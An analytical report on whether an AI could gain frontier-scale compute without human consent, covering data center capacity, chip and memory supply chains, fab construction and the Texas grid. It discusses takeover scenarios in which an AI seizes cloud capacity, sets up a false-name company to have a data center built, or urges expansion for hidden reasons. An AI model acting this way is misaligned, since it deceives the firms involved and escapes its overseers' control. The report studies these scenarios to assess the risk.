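# Why frontier-scale AI computing depends on human supply chains, power and construction

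## What frontier-scale compute is and what acquiring it would mean

Large AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on specialised chips. The biggest data centers hold hundreds of thousands of these chips and can draw as much electricity as a city. People in the field call the computing capacity that these chips provide *compute*. Developers need compute to train a model, which means adjusting the model's billions of internal numbers until it performs well, and then to run copies of the finished model for users.

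Compute also matters in debates about whether an AI system could escape human control. In some scenarios, a system gains as much compute as the largest developers have, without its owners' consent. Sceptics answer that chips, electricity and buildings depend on long chains of human workers, and that no AI could replace those workers or speed up their work much in the time such scenarios allow. Others reply that the AI could seize existing computers, get firms to build for it, or eventually use robots. Much of the disagreement depends on how much compute is involved and what counts as acquiring it.

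*Frontier-scale compute* means computing capacity comparable to what the leading AI developers use to train and run their largest models. Those developers keep adding capacity, so any figure for it needs a date. It relies on *accelerators*, chips that do the arithmetic of AI models far faster than ordinary processors. These include Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and a few other lines.

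### The largest sites

Many of the public figures on AI data centers come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the centers' size from satellite images, permits and company filings. It ranks them by IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW). For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The next largest sites are Colossus 2 in Memphis and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas.

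Power alone is a poor measure of computing capacity because accelerators differ in speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore uses H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match a set of chips in peak 8-bit operations per second. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. This measure compares chip specifications, and real performance can differ. The table gives the capacity of the three sites in H100-equivalents, with figures from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), *Colossus 2* (2026) and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026).

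| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | IT power | H100-equivalents | Capital cost | Estimate of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | $39.3 billion | October 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | Anthropic, Cursor, SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | $35.8 billion | August 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | $31.2 billion | November 2026 |

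New Carlisle has the most power of the three sites but the least computing capacity, because Amazon filled it with Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than the Nvidia chips at the other two. Its lead in power is uncertain, since it is only about 10% ahead of Colossus 2 and Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of its power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. These figures are for the power a site can draw, which may be more than it draws on a given day.

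The costs in the table are also uncertain, because they are calculated from the power figures. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies a flat rate of $38 billion per gigawatt (1,000 MW) of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. Owners may have paid quite different amounts, but the order of magnitude, tens of billions of dollars per site, is enough here.

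A leading developer uses more than one site. OpenAI is the only one to have disclosed its total capacity over time in units of power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts that capacity at about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 range from 615,000 H100-equivalents at SpaceXAI to 1.74 million at OpenAI, with Anthropic at 1.19 million, though most of these estimates have wide margins. Frontier-scale compute at that time therefore meant roughly 0.6 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. By late 2026 single sites had reached a million, and a gigawatt is a convenient round figure for the power used by a site of that size.

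### From a gigawatt to a number of chips

The conversion needs one sourced number, the power that a chip takes up once it sits in a working server. SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, gave one in the filing for its stock-market listing. As Epoch AI quotes it, the first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors on about 210 MW. Dividing the power by the chips gives 1.91 kilowatts each. That covers the chip and its share of the server around it, including memory and ordinary processors. Other IT equipment in the building adds 14% by Epoch AI's rule of thumb, so the full formula is:

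IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Each GB200 processor accounts for 2.18 kilowatts of IT power, so one gigawatt supplies about 460,000 of them. On paper, each does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so one gigawatt supports nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI estimates that a building at Abilene has about 50,000 GB200s and 103 MW of IT power, or 2.06 kilowatts per GB200. At that rate, a gigawatt would power about 485,000, which differs from the earlier result by about 5%. The type of chip makes a much bigger difference. New Carlisle had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips on 398 MW in October 2025, so a gigawatt there would power about 1.25 million chips but provide less computing. Strictly, a GB200 is a "superchip" with two GPUs, but Epoch AI finds that people in the industry who quote a number of GB200s usually mean single GPUs, and the calculations above count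 them that way.

Epoch AI assumes by default that a gigawatt of IT power requires a peak supply of about 1.2 gigawatts at companies such as Google and Amazon, and about 1.4 gigawatts elsewhere. The extra power goes to cooling, lighting and losses in the power equipment.

### What already exists and what is new each year

The *stock* of compute is the total that exists, and the *flow* is the new compute added each year. By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold accelerators equal to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* assumes that a chip takes three months to get from sale to use, which would mean about 16 million of those were in operation. According to Epoch AI, the stock had tripled within the year, and the new capacity installed in 2025 was 2.7 times that of 2024. If the stock tripled, two-thirds of the 16 million were added in 2025, a flow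 of between 10 and 11 million H100-equivalents.

A million H100-equivalents was therefore about a sixteenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and about a tenth of what the industry added that year. Most of the world's AI compute was used for something other than frontier AI. Summing Epoch AI's median estimates, the five leading developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than two-fifths of the total. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

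Because so much new compute is being added, any fixed amount soon stops being frontier-scale. Epoch AI calculates that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and projects that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. An AI that spent two years assembling the equivalent of today's Colossus 2 would have a data center that was only average by then.

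How much compute an AI would want depends on whether it plans to train a new model or run more copies of an existing one (*inference*). The chips in a training run all work on the same model and constantly exchange results, so developers prefer to keep them on one site. Copies of a finished model can run far apart. In October 2025 Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that the complex was spread over Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi and that most of the chips did inference. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and the rest for research and training. An AI could run many copies of itself on scattered chips, but it would have a harder time training a stronger successor without a large, tightly connected cluster.

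### Building, capture and direction

An AI could gain compute in three ways. *Building* means using machines that the AI controls to make new capacity, from the chips to the power supply. *Capture* means taking control of existing capacity, for instance by breaking into a cloud provider's systems or taking over the machines on which the AI already runs. *Direction* means getting people and firms to supply capacity by paying, persuading or deceiving them. This capacity can be existing or new, since a firm might rent out chips it already has or build a new site to order.

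Writers often ask whether an AI could acquire compute "autonomously", but the word is hard to apply to particular cases.

An AI that earns some money online and rents eight accelerators from a cloud provider, without being told to, has acquired compute autonomously but not at frontier scale. Eight GB200 processors need about 17 kilowatts and match some 20 H100s, while OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was more than 80,000 times as large. Contracts to rent compute at that level are so large that the seller will want to know who the customer is. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* mentions one between SpaceX and Anthropic worth $1.25 billion a month.

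The reverse case is an AI whose developer is already expanding its data centers. Amazon has cleared land at New Carlisle for fourteen more buildings, which would take the site to about 1,925 MW in early 2028. Anthropic uses the site, so future versions of Claude may well run there. This is clearly frontier-scale compute, but no model has acquired it, because people planned the expansion and can give the capacity to another model or switch it off. That control is only partly reassuring, since the compute would already be there if a model later turned against its developer. If the model had urged the expansion for reasons it hid from the developer, it would start to look as if the model were directing the expansion.

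The hardest case is an AI that sets up a company under a false name, hires a builder, orders the chips and ends up in control of a finished data center. People do all the construction work, so in one sense the AI has done very little by itself. But they were deceived about who the customer was, and none agreed to hand a data center to an AI.

"Autonomously" can thus mean without human labor or without human consent, and the false-name case is autonomous only in the second sense. That sense is the one that matters for anyone worried about losing control of AI. If an AI has lasting control of a gigawatt against the wishes of those responsible for it, the problem is equally serious whether or not human electricians wired the building.

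### The sceptical argument

In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Frontier-scale compute needs vast numbers of recent chips, together with the power and buildings to run them.
2. New capacity of this kind comes only from chains of work that people do.
3. An AI can neither replace that work nor greatly shorten it within the time that takeover scenarios allow.
4. So an AI cannot acquire frontier-scale compute by itself in that time.

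The figures above support premise 1 for present-day AI. The premise would matter less if future systems could achieve their goals with a small fraction of the chips, which the argument does not rule out.

*The Silicon Leash*, a blog post by dnhkng, argues for premises 2 and 3, claiming that even a superintelligent AI would depend on the human-run chip supply chain "for at least 10-20 years". The post traces that dependence from chips to the factories that make them, which take three to five years to build, then to the suppliers of the factories' machines, and finally to a functioning economy and people willing to work in it. It concludes, unusually, that AI and humanity will need to strike a bargain. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist at Understanding AI, is sceptical on similar grounds in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, his debate with Ajeya Cotra. He puts the chance that AI could sustain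 itself without people within 20 years at under 10%, and his median guess is 50 years. Surviving without people is a stricter test than acquiring a gigawatt of compute, so his estimates support premise 3 only indirectly.

The conclusion is ambiguous in the same way as "autonomously". If "by itself" means without human labor, step 4 follows from the premises, at least for new capacity. If it means without human consent, the argument also needs the premise that people would not do the work for an AI, either knowingly or by mistake.

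Those who expect capture deny that an advanced AI would need new capacity, since millions of accelerators are already running. They are mostly people who think such an AI would be very good at breaking into computers. Those who expect direction think the AI would have human cooperation, and Lee accepts a version of this. He thinks an AI could in theory run a society through people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do all the work, though he doubts that people would put up with it. Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, points to robots and denies premise 3, at least over the longer run. She thinks it more likely than not that AI will be able to sustain and expand itself without human labor within ten years. Her ten years run from the present, but takeover scenarios usually count from when AI matches human experts, and one can't infer from her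 forecast how long AI would still need human labor after that point.

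## Making the chips

Accelerators have the longest supply chain of anything in a data center. At several stages, only one firm or a handful can do the work, and a new factory takes years to build. How much this supports the sceptical argument depends on what the work involves and which parts a more capable AI could speed up.

### From wafer to accelerator

An accelerator starts as a *wafer*, a polished disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. Two Japanese firms, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, are the largest suppliers. A chip factory, or *fab*, then builds transistors and the wiring between them on the wafer, one layer at a time. Most layers go through the same loop:

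1. In *deposition*, a machine coats the wafer with a thin film, for example of metal or an insulator.
2. In *lithography*, other machines cover the film with a light-sensitive coating and project the pattern of the layer onto it.
3. Chemicals wash away part of the coating according to the pattern, and *etching* removes the film that this leaves bare.
4. Further machines clean and inspect the wafer before the next layer.

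An advanced chip has dozens of layers, and turning bare silicon into a finished wafer takes months and more than a thousand steps. The steps interact in ways that engineers don't fully understand, so a small change early in the process can cause defects hundreds of steps later.

Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make most of the deposition and etching machines. In lithography, the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes machines that print with it. An EUV machine produces the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Glass lenses would absorb this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors made by the German firm Zeiss. ASML's revenue from 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026 was €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13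 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

Leading-edge fabs make chips in volume with the most advanced processes. Three companies run them: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. TSMC makes the main accelerators of Nvidia, Google and Amazon. The industry labels each process generation with a length, such as 5, 3 or 2 nanometers. A smaller number means a newer process, though the label no longer matches the size of any part of the chip.

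A machine tests each chip on a finished wafer by touching it with fine probes. The share of chips that work is the *yield*. At a yield of 70%, the fab throws away three chips in ten.

The processor then needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply data fast enough. HBM consists of memory chips in a stack, often 8 or 12 high, with wiring running up through it. Only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in large volumes. *Advanced packaging* mounts the processor chips and the HBM stacks side by side on a shared base with very fine wiring. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, and Intel offers a rival called EMIB. Packages keep getting larger. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports that TSMC is mass-producing packages with a base 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine exposes at once, and that more than 98% of them work. TSMC plans a base 14 times the exposed area for 2028, with room for up to 20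 HBM stacks. After final tests, the finished accelerator goes to a server maker.

People do very little of the chipmaking by hand. In a modern fab, carriers on overhead rails move wafers between machines, and software routes them. The remaining manual work is mostly installing, maintaining and repairing the machines. Engineers do the rest of the human work at desks, choosing the settings for each step and tracing defects to their causes.

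### TSMC's first fab in Arizona

TSMC had plenty of money and decades of experience when it announced a fab in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. Construction started in April 2021 on a schedule its chairman later called aggressive, according to KTAR, a Phoenix news station. In 2022 the company added a second fab and tripled its planned investment to $40 billion, according to DatacenterDynamics' *TSMC delays $40bn chip fab in Arizona due to skilled worker shortage*.

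In July 2023, as TSMC was fitting out the first building, its chairman at the time, Mark Liu, moved the start of production from 2024 to 2025. He told analysts that there was "an insufficient amount of skilled workers" (Fortune, 2023). Shilov (2023), in *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers*, explains that too few workers had the skills to install machines in the cleanroom, the dust-free hall where a fab processes its wafers, and that this was slowing the installation. TSMC sent hundreds of people from Taiwan who knew its fabs to help.

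Labor relations were also a problem. The Fortune article *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024) mentions workers' struggles with safety and management, and an agreement with the construction unions in late 2023. The table shows how the target dates moved.

| Date of the statement | First fab to start production | Second fab to start production |
|---|---|---|
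| 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| July 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
| October 2024 | 2025 | 2027 or 2028 |
| October 2026 | already producing | third quarter of 2027 |

The first fab beat the revised date. In January 2025 TSMC's management told investors that volume production had begun in the last quarter of 2024, about three and a half years after construction started and more than four years after the announcement. Fortune reported that by October 2024 early production in Arizona already had a higher yield than TSMC's plants in Taiwan. TSMC had the advantage of starting with a 4-nanometer process it already ran in Taiwan, so it had done most of the learning on that process before the Arizona fab opened.

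*台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an account of TSMC's October 2026 investor call, reports that the second fab's building is complete, that crews are installing the machines and that production there should also start slightly ahead of plan. A third Arizona fab could follow from 2028, according to 周.

Building in Taiwan is quicker. On the same call, TSMC announced an extra 3-nanometer fab in the city of Tainan, to start volume production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement. Some preparation may have come earlier, but the contrast with Arizona is still large. EMSNow's *TSMC delays US chip fab opening, says US talent is insufficient* quotes Peter Wennink, who ran ASML at the time of the Arizona delay, as saying that people had refined the skill of building fabs over a couple of decades in only a few places, mainly Taiwan and South Korea. If he is right, much of the extra time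 in Arizona went on assembling experienced crews. An AI trying to build fabs without such crews would face the same problem anywhere.

### How fast output is growing

Shortages of EUV machines, packaging and memory all limited the supply of accelerators in late 2026, and in each case the suppliers were expanding.

Fabs make today's chips with ASML's standard, or "low-NA", EUV machines. ASML (2026) puts its capacity for these machines at around 65 in 2026. It plans to add 30% for 2027 and is investigating another 30% for 2028. Tom's Hardware gives 44 machines for 2025 and calculates that the two increases would mean about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. ASML also makes a few "high-NA" machines, which print finer detail.

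Going from 44 machines to 65 is a rise of almost half in one year. The later increases don't need new cleanrooms, according to the summary of ASML's July call in StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), because ASML can fit them into its existing buildings. So ASML had room to grow, and customers' commitments to buy prompted it to use that room.

Even so, ASML expects to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028. Krish Sankar, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, estimates that TSMC could get 38 of 88 EUV machines in 2027 but would want about 45 (quoted in Lapedus, 2026, *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*).

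TSMC is adding 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and another five or six abroad. It expects its yearly output of 2-nanometer chips to double in 2027. 吳 (2026) reports in *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* that CoWoS packaging capacity was also still short of demand in October 2026, although TSMC was adding a great deal every year.

Memory may stay scarce the longest. SK hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 because the newest processes are difficult and plants take time to build. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reported that the company told investors its HBM and ordinary memory chips were "effectively sold out" through 2029. Long-term contracts already cover more than half of SK hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028, which supports its account of a shortage, though a supplier has reasons to overstate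 its orders to shareholders.

Some of the delay in memory is deliberate. 권 and 박 (2026) report in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as SK hynix could supply. The company was bringing forward work on the frames of its new fabs in Yongin and Cheongju, but to guard against a glut, it planned to open their cleanrooms in stages and bring in machines only as demand required. A buyer who took on the risk of a glut could probably shorten that part of the delay.

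*需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports a warning from SK hynix's managers that more fabs do not automatically mean more supply. HBM takes more resources to make than ordinary memory, and each new process adds less capacity than the one before. Accelerator makers have begun to adapt to the shortage by using stacks of 8 memory chips instead of 12, so the same number of chips makes more stacks.

### A fab engineer's estimate

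An engineer at a Samsung fab in the United States, who has spent more than three years developing AI for chip factories, has tried to estimate how much AI could speed up chipmaking. He asks how the growth of chip production would change over the next two to three years if an AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed.

He starts from a projection by SEMI, the industry's trade association, that capacity for advanced chips (7 nanometers and below) will grow by 14% a year. He estimates that the AI would make this capacity grow 20 to 30% faster, at 16.8 to 18.2% a year. For chips of all kinds, growth would rise from 7% to between 8.4 and 9.1% a year. His estimates are the same if capable humanoid robots arrive together with the AI. After three years, the faster growth would result in only 8 to 11% more advanced capacity than without the AI.

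He reaches this result even though he thinks the AI might finish the desk work of process and yield engineers a hundred or a thousand times faster, and would also help with planning factories and training technicians. He argues that other things would then limit the speed of progress.

Chip production depends first on the supply of machines. ASML relies on specialised suppliers whose own capacity is limited, and precision parts such as mirrors take time to grind. Assembling an EUV machine takes four to five months, or seven to nine including setup in the fab, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for delivery. The engineer gives ASML's output as about 65 machines a quarter in some places and 65 a year in others. ASML's own figure is around 65 a year, and this lower number supports his argument better.

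Engineers then have to learn how to get a good yield from the new process. They run wafers through it, look for defects, change the settings and run more wafers. Leading-edge fabs have typically needed one to two years for this. TSMC's schedule for its next process, A14, is similar, with trial production planned for 2027 and volume production for 2028. An AI could analyse each batch of results almost at once, but it would still have to wait for the next wafers.

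He also lists steps that take a fixed time. Concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength, and engineers have to run new equipment for weeks or months to find the faults that only appear with use. Crews can't install machines until the building is ready. A fab's *critical path*, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, consists mostly of steps like these. He estimates that building a fab takes from 18 months in Taiwan to 38 in the United States, and thinks better planning would save three to six months, which is at most a sixth of the time in the United States and a third in Taiwan.

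He thinks robots would change little, because fabs have already automated nearly everything except repairs. Specialised machines are more reliable than a humanoid robot would be and don't bring dust into the cleanroom. A robot that put the wrong seal into a €240 million machine could do enormous damage, so fab operators would want to test one for months before trusting it. Even perfectly reliable robots might add less than 1% to output, by reducing scrap.

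He also denies that a lack of technicians holds fabs back for long, since entry-level courses take eight to ten weeks and full qualification takes about two years. A shortage of skilled workers affected TSMC's schedule in Arizona, but those workers were specialists in installing machines, while his figures are for the technicians who maintain them afterwards.

He says the estimate is a guess. He is 70 to 80% confident in his analysis of the bottlenecks, but much less sure about what the AI could do and how that would affect production. Chipmakers keep secret much of the data that would settle the matter. He doesn't calculate the 20 to 30% from the individual delays, so readers can't check how much each one contributes.

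ASML's plans allow a rough test of the estimate. Suppose that EUV machines are the only limit, and that a year's supply of 65 raises advanced capacity by 14%. If ASML supplies 85 machines the next year and 110 the year after, capacity would grow by about 16% and then 18%. The engineer expects the AI to produce these growth rates, but here they would come from an expansion that ASML is undertaking for ordinary commercial reasons. The 14% baseline therefore looks too low for the present boom, unless memory, packaging or a lack of fabs holds growth back. The engineer could still be right that AI would raise the growth rate by only a fifth or a third, but from a higher baseline.

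### Ways around the limits

His figure is also a poor guide to the supply of accelerators, because it covers all advanced chips, including those in phones and laptops. Capacity growth of 14% can't account for the tripling of the world's AI compute in 2025. Most of the increase must have come from better chip designs and from accelerators taking a larger share of the wafers. TSMC is also moving capacity between processes, for instance by converting 5-nanometer equipment to make 3-nanometer chips. An AI that could influence what existing fabs produce could gain a lot of compute before anyone finished a new fab, though this would work only until accelerators had taken most of the wafers.

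Better yields would increase output without any new machines. Raising them from 70% to 90% would give 29% more working chips from the same wafers. The engineer, who works on improving yields, agrees that AI could help a great deal. But a fab can make such a gain only once per process, and where yields are already high, as in TSMC's packaging, there is almost no room for improvement.

Simulation might replace some of the trial runs. The engineer says he would change his mind if an AI could predict yields accurately without real wafers, but he thinks this would require simulating physics almost perfectly at the nanometer scale. Many defects come from contamination or from machines drifting out of adjustment, which a model of the chip itself would miss, and some appear only when a fab is running at full volume. This seems a good argument that fabs will still need test wafers, but a weaker argument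 that they will need as many. A simulation that ruled out half of the bad settings in advance could save months on each new process, even if it got many details wrong.

A new process design could avoid EUV altogether or get more out of each machine. High-NA machines give an idea of how long a large change takes. ASML shipped the first one to Intel in late 2023. Intel has since exposed more than a million wafers on them and plans to use them for a new process in 2028, while TSMC intends to wait until 2030 or 2031. High-NA improves an existing technology and comes from the firm that already makes it, but it will still have taken over four years to get from first delivery to volume production. An entirely different method of printing chips would probably take longer, unless an AI could greatly reduce the number of experiments needed.

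Smaller improvements come sooner and don't need a breakthrough. ASML's next standard model, due in early 2027, will process up to 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, a gain of 13%. The company also sells upgrades for machines already in use, which can raise a fab's capacity much sooner than new machines can. A more capable AI might find more improvements of this kind.

Older generations of chips offer another way around the EUV limit. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, an accelerator from 2020, on a 7-nanometer process that used deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography and no EUV machines. ASML can build about 130 of the most advanced DUV machines in 2026, twice the number of EUV machines it can build. An A100 is rated for about a third as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 and draws 400 watts instead of 700. Matching a million H100s would take about 3.2 million A100s and about 80% more electricity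 for the chips. It would also take about three times as many packages and memory stacks, which would worsen the shortages of both.

The engineer accepts that an AI could also get by with fewer chips, improving itself rapidly through better algorithms that get more out of existing hardware. He says his estimate doesn't rule this out.

### What fab workers know

The engineer's estimate assumes that the fabs keep their staff. In the debate with Cotra, Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thinks it could well take the rest of humanity decades to get the fabs running again. Thousands of people in Taiwan have *tacit knowledge*, practical know-how that nobody has written down, such as which settings on a particular machine prevent a certain problem.

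Cotra gives two answers. First, AI systems might already have the knowledge by then. Automating the work of an expert at TSMC would be profitable, so companies would have trained AI to do it through *reinforcement learning*, in which a system practises a task and gets rewarded for good results. Second, AI might become so good at learning that it wouldn't need the experts. It would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

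Lee doubts that the first kind of training would be as profitable as Cotra expects. A fab without people would save on wages, but it might not produce many more chips. He suspects most routine tasks in fabs are already automated and that people are there mainly because machines sometimes break. Cotra replies that the profit would come from having more fabs, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but he wonders whether the obstacle to building them is the physical work or the difficulty of passing on what the Taiwanese experts know.

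In Arizona, TSMC passed on enough of the knowledge for a new workforce to reach high yields in a few years. But it flew in hundreds of people who already had that knowledge, and Lee's thought experiment removes those people. Arizona therefore offers some support for Cotra's first answer, but only if someone has recorded the experts' work, or trained an AI on it, while they are still there. An AI that broke with its developer would also need access to that record, and chipmakers guard such information closely.

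The time it takes to process wafers is a problem for Cotra's second answer. If a run takes three months, an AI learning by trial and error gets about four full rounds a year. It can try many settings in parallel, and fabs already save time by running some test wafers through only the steps under study. These methods give more information per round, but finding problems that depend on the whole sequence still takes a full run. Experienced crews with the machine makers' engineers on call need one or two years to get a new process working well.

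In Lee's scenario those engineers would be gone too. ASML took in €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 from servicing and upgrading machines its customers already owned. An AI trying to restart a fab would have to do that maintenance itself, on some of the most complicated machines ever built, while still learning to use them. A few months would not be enough, though decades may be too pessimistic for a system that learns much faster than people do.

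## Getting the electricity

Sceptics often treat the electricity grid as a second hard limit on AI computing, after chipmaking. Supplying a gigawatt requires equipment with long waiting lists, crews to install it and approval from several authorities. Some of these obstacles are physical, but others are rules or prices, which an AI with money or political backing might be able to change.

### What a gigawatt requires

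A one-gigawatt data center needs power stations that can supply that much day and night, which is about the output of one large nuclear reactor. It also needs *transmission* capacity, or room on the high-voltage lines between the power stations and the site. At the site, large transformers in a *substation* lower the voltage, and switchgear, made up of heavy switches and circuit breakers, cuts off any part that develops a fault. Smaller transformers, with their own switchgear, then lower the voltage in stages until the servers can use it. The *grid connection* consists of the studies, contracts and equipment that let a site draw a stated amount of power from the public network.

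Manufacturers build large transformers to order. Workers wind copper around a steel core, insulate it with paper, dry the assembly in an oven and seal it in a tank of oil. A finished transformer can weigh hundreds of tons, so it travels on special trucks or rail cars. Line crews and electricians then install and test it on site.

The International Energy Agency reported in early 2025 that buyers were waiting up to four years for large power transformers and two to three years for cables. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a power transformer in the United States at about 128 weeks, or two and a half years, in mid-2025.

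Gas turbines were at least as scarce. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the large ones. In late 2025 GE Vernova expected to end the year with orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts of turbines, which is four years of production at the rate of about 20 gigawatts a year it planned to reach in mid-2026. Turbine makers can add assembly lines, but they also depend on a few foundries that cast the blades for the hottest part of the machine.

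### Connecting to the Texas grid

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages the main power grid in Texas, the fastest-growing data center market in the United States. It classes any site that wants 75 MW or more as a large load. Until 2026, the local transmission company studied each large load separately. Its engineers first modelled how power would flow with the new site attached, both normally and if a line failed. They then calculated the currents in a short circuit, and finally checked whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance.

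This stopped working when the number of requests rose sharply, because each new project could force engineers to redo the studies of projects further along (ERCOT, 2026). In June 2026 the state's Public Utility Commission approved a new process in which ERCOT studies a group of projects together. ERCOT calls the first group Batch Zero. The table shows the original schedule.

| Step | What happens | Planned date |
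|---|---|---|
| Application | The developer submits technical studies, a computer model of the site's electrical behavior and proof that it controls the land | July 2026 |
| Classification | ERCOT accepts the project's earlier studies, puts it in the group study or excludes it | August 2026 |
| Group study | ERCOT works out how much power the grid can reliably deliver to each project in each year up to 2032 | Results by April 9, 2027 |
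| Commitment | The developer signs a connection agreement and posts financial security | Second quarter of 2027 |
| Transmission plan | ERCOT repeats the study without the projects that dropped out and settles which lines and substations the grid needs | Fall 2027 |
| Network upgrades | Transmission companies build them | Varies by project |
| Energizing | ERCOT checks that the grid will remain stable and approves the first use of power | The check begins five to eight months before power flows |

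A developer may get less power than it asked for. Under the rules in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), an ordinary site that asks for a gigawatt could receive as little as 100 MW in 2028 and more in later years, as grid upgrades come into service. If the grid can't deliver 100 MW in a given year, the site gets no power that year.

The deposit is small by industry standards. Some projects can skip the group study because they already have valid studies. If those studies don't include the cost of the necessary grid upgrades, the default security is $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a gigawatt. Epoch AI's flat rate for a gigawatt of IT power is $38 billion, about 760 times as much. The developer also pays for its own connecting lines and substation work, which a company able to buy the chips can afford.

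The rules also require evidence of physical progress. One way to skip the study is to have ordered every piece of equipment with a lead time of 18 months or more and told the utility to start building the connection. Another requires binding contracts with a general contractor and a substation contractor, who must hold a Texas electrical license or use licensed subcontractors. Both also require the developer to have secured the land.

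Once a project is approved, getting power may take another two to three years. ERCOT approved an 830 MW project at Galaxy Digital's Helios campus in Texas in January 2026, and Galaxy expects to energize it in 2028, according to the company's *Galaxy Provides Update on ERCOT Batch Zero Large Load Classifications*. A developer starting from nothing in late 2026 would have missed Batch Zero, the first batch, and ERCOT planned to open the next one in summer 2027. If that batch ran at the pace planned for the first and construction took as long as Galaxy expects for its project, the site would get power in 2030 or 2031.

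An AI could probably shorten the desk work. Part of the delay comes from poor submissions. ERCOT (2026) reported in August that only about 18% of the 290 computer models of sites it had reviewed were acceptable when first submitted. A system that could prepare correct models and run the grid studies in days might save most of the nine months between application and allocation. It would save much less of the following two or three years, when crews wait for equipment and build.

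### The pause of August 2026

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the commission and ERCOT to audit the data centers seeking connections before letting them proceed. ERCOT issued its *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026) that afternoon. ERCOT postponed the group study and stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more approval to energize.

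Seventeen projects were affected almost at once. They had completed every ERCOT step except approval to switch on in 2026. Together they planned to reach a peak demand of 6,608 MW over five years.

National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) treats the governor's order as covering data centers of every size. ERCOT applied the pause more narrowly and could still approve data centers between 25 and 75 MW, as well as factories and other large loads. In April, ERCOT had counted 157 data centers and cryptocurrency mines in that range, with a combined demand of about 8,766 MW. The order also did not seem to apply to the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, or to sites that generate all their own power and never connect to the grid.

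For the audit, ERCOT checked whether projects met the conditions for Batch Zero by asking for documents such as deeds, permits and purchase orders, and by inspecting some sites. It also sent a survey of about 130 questions on finances, power, water, effects on neighbors and ownership. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reported that 461 data centers were to receive the survey, 214 of them below the 75 MW threshold.

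A second pause followed on September 21, when Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing permits for data centers. The agency handles the air-pollution permits a site needs to burn gas on its own land, so the order threatened the most obvious way around the first pause. The order was hard to enforce, and La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that advocacy groups noticed some construction permits still going through. The agency then suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made applicants submit on paper.

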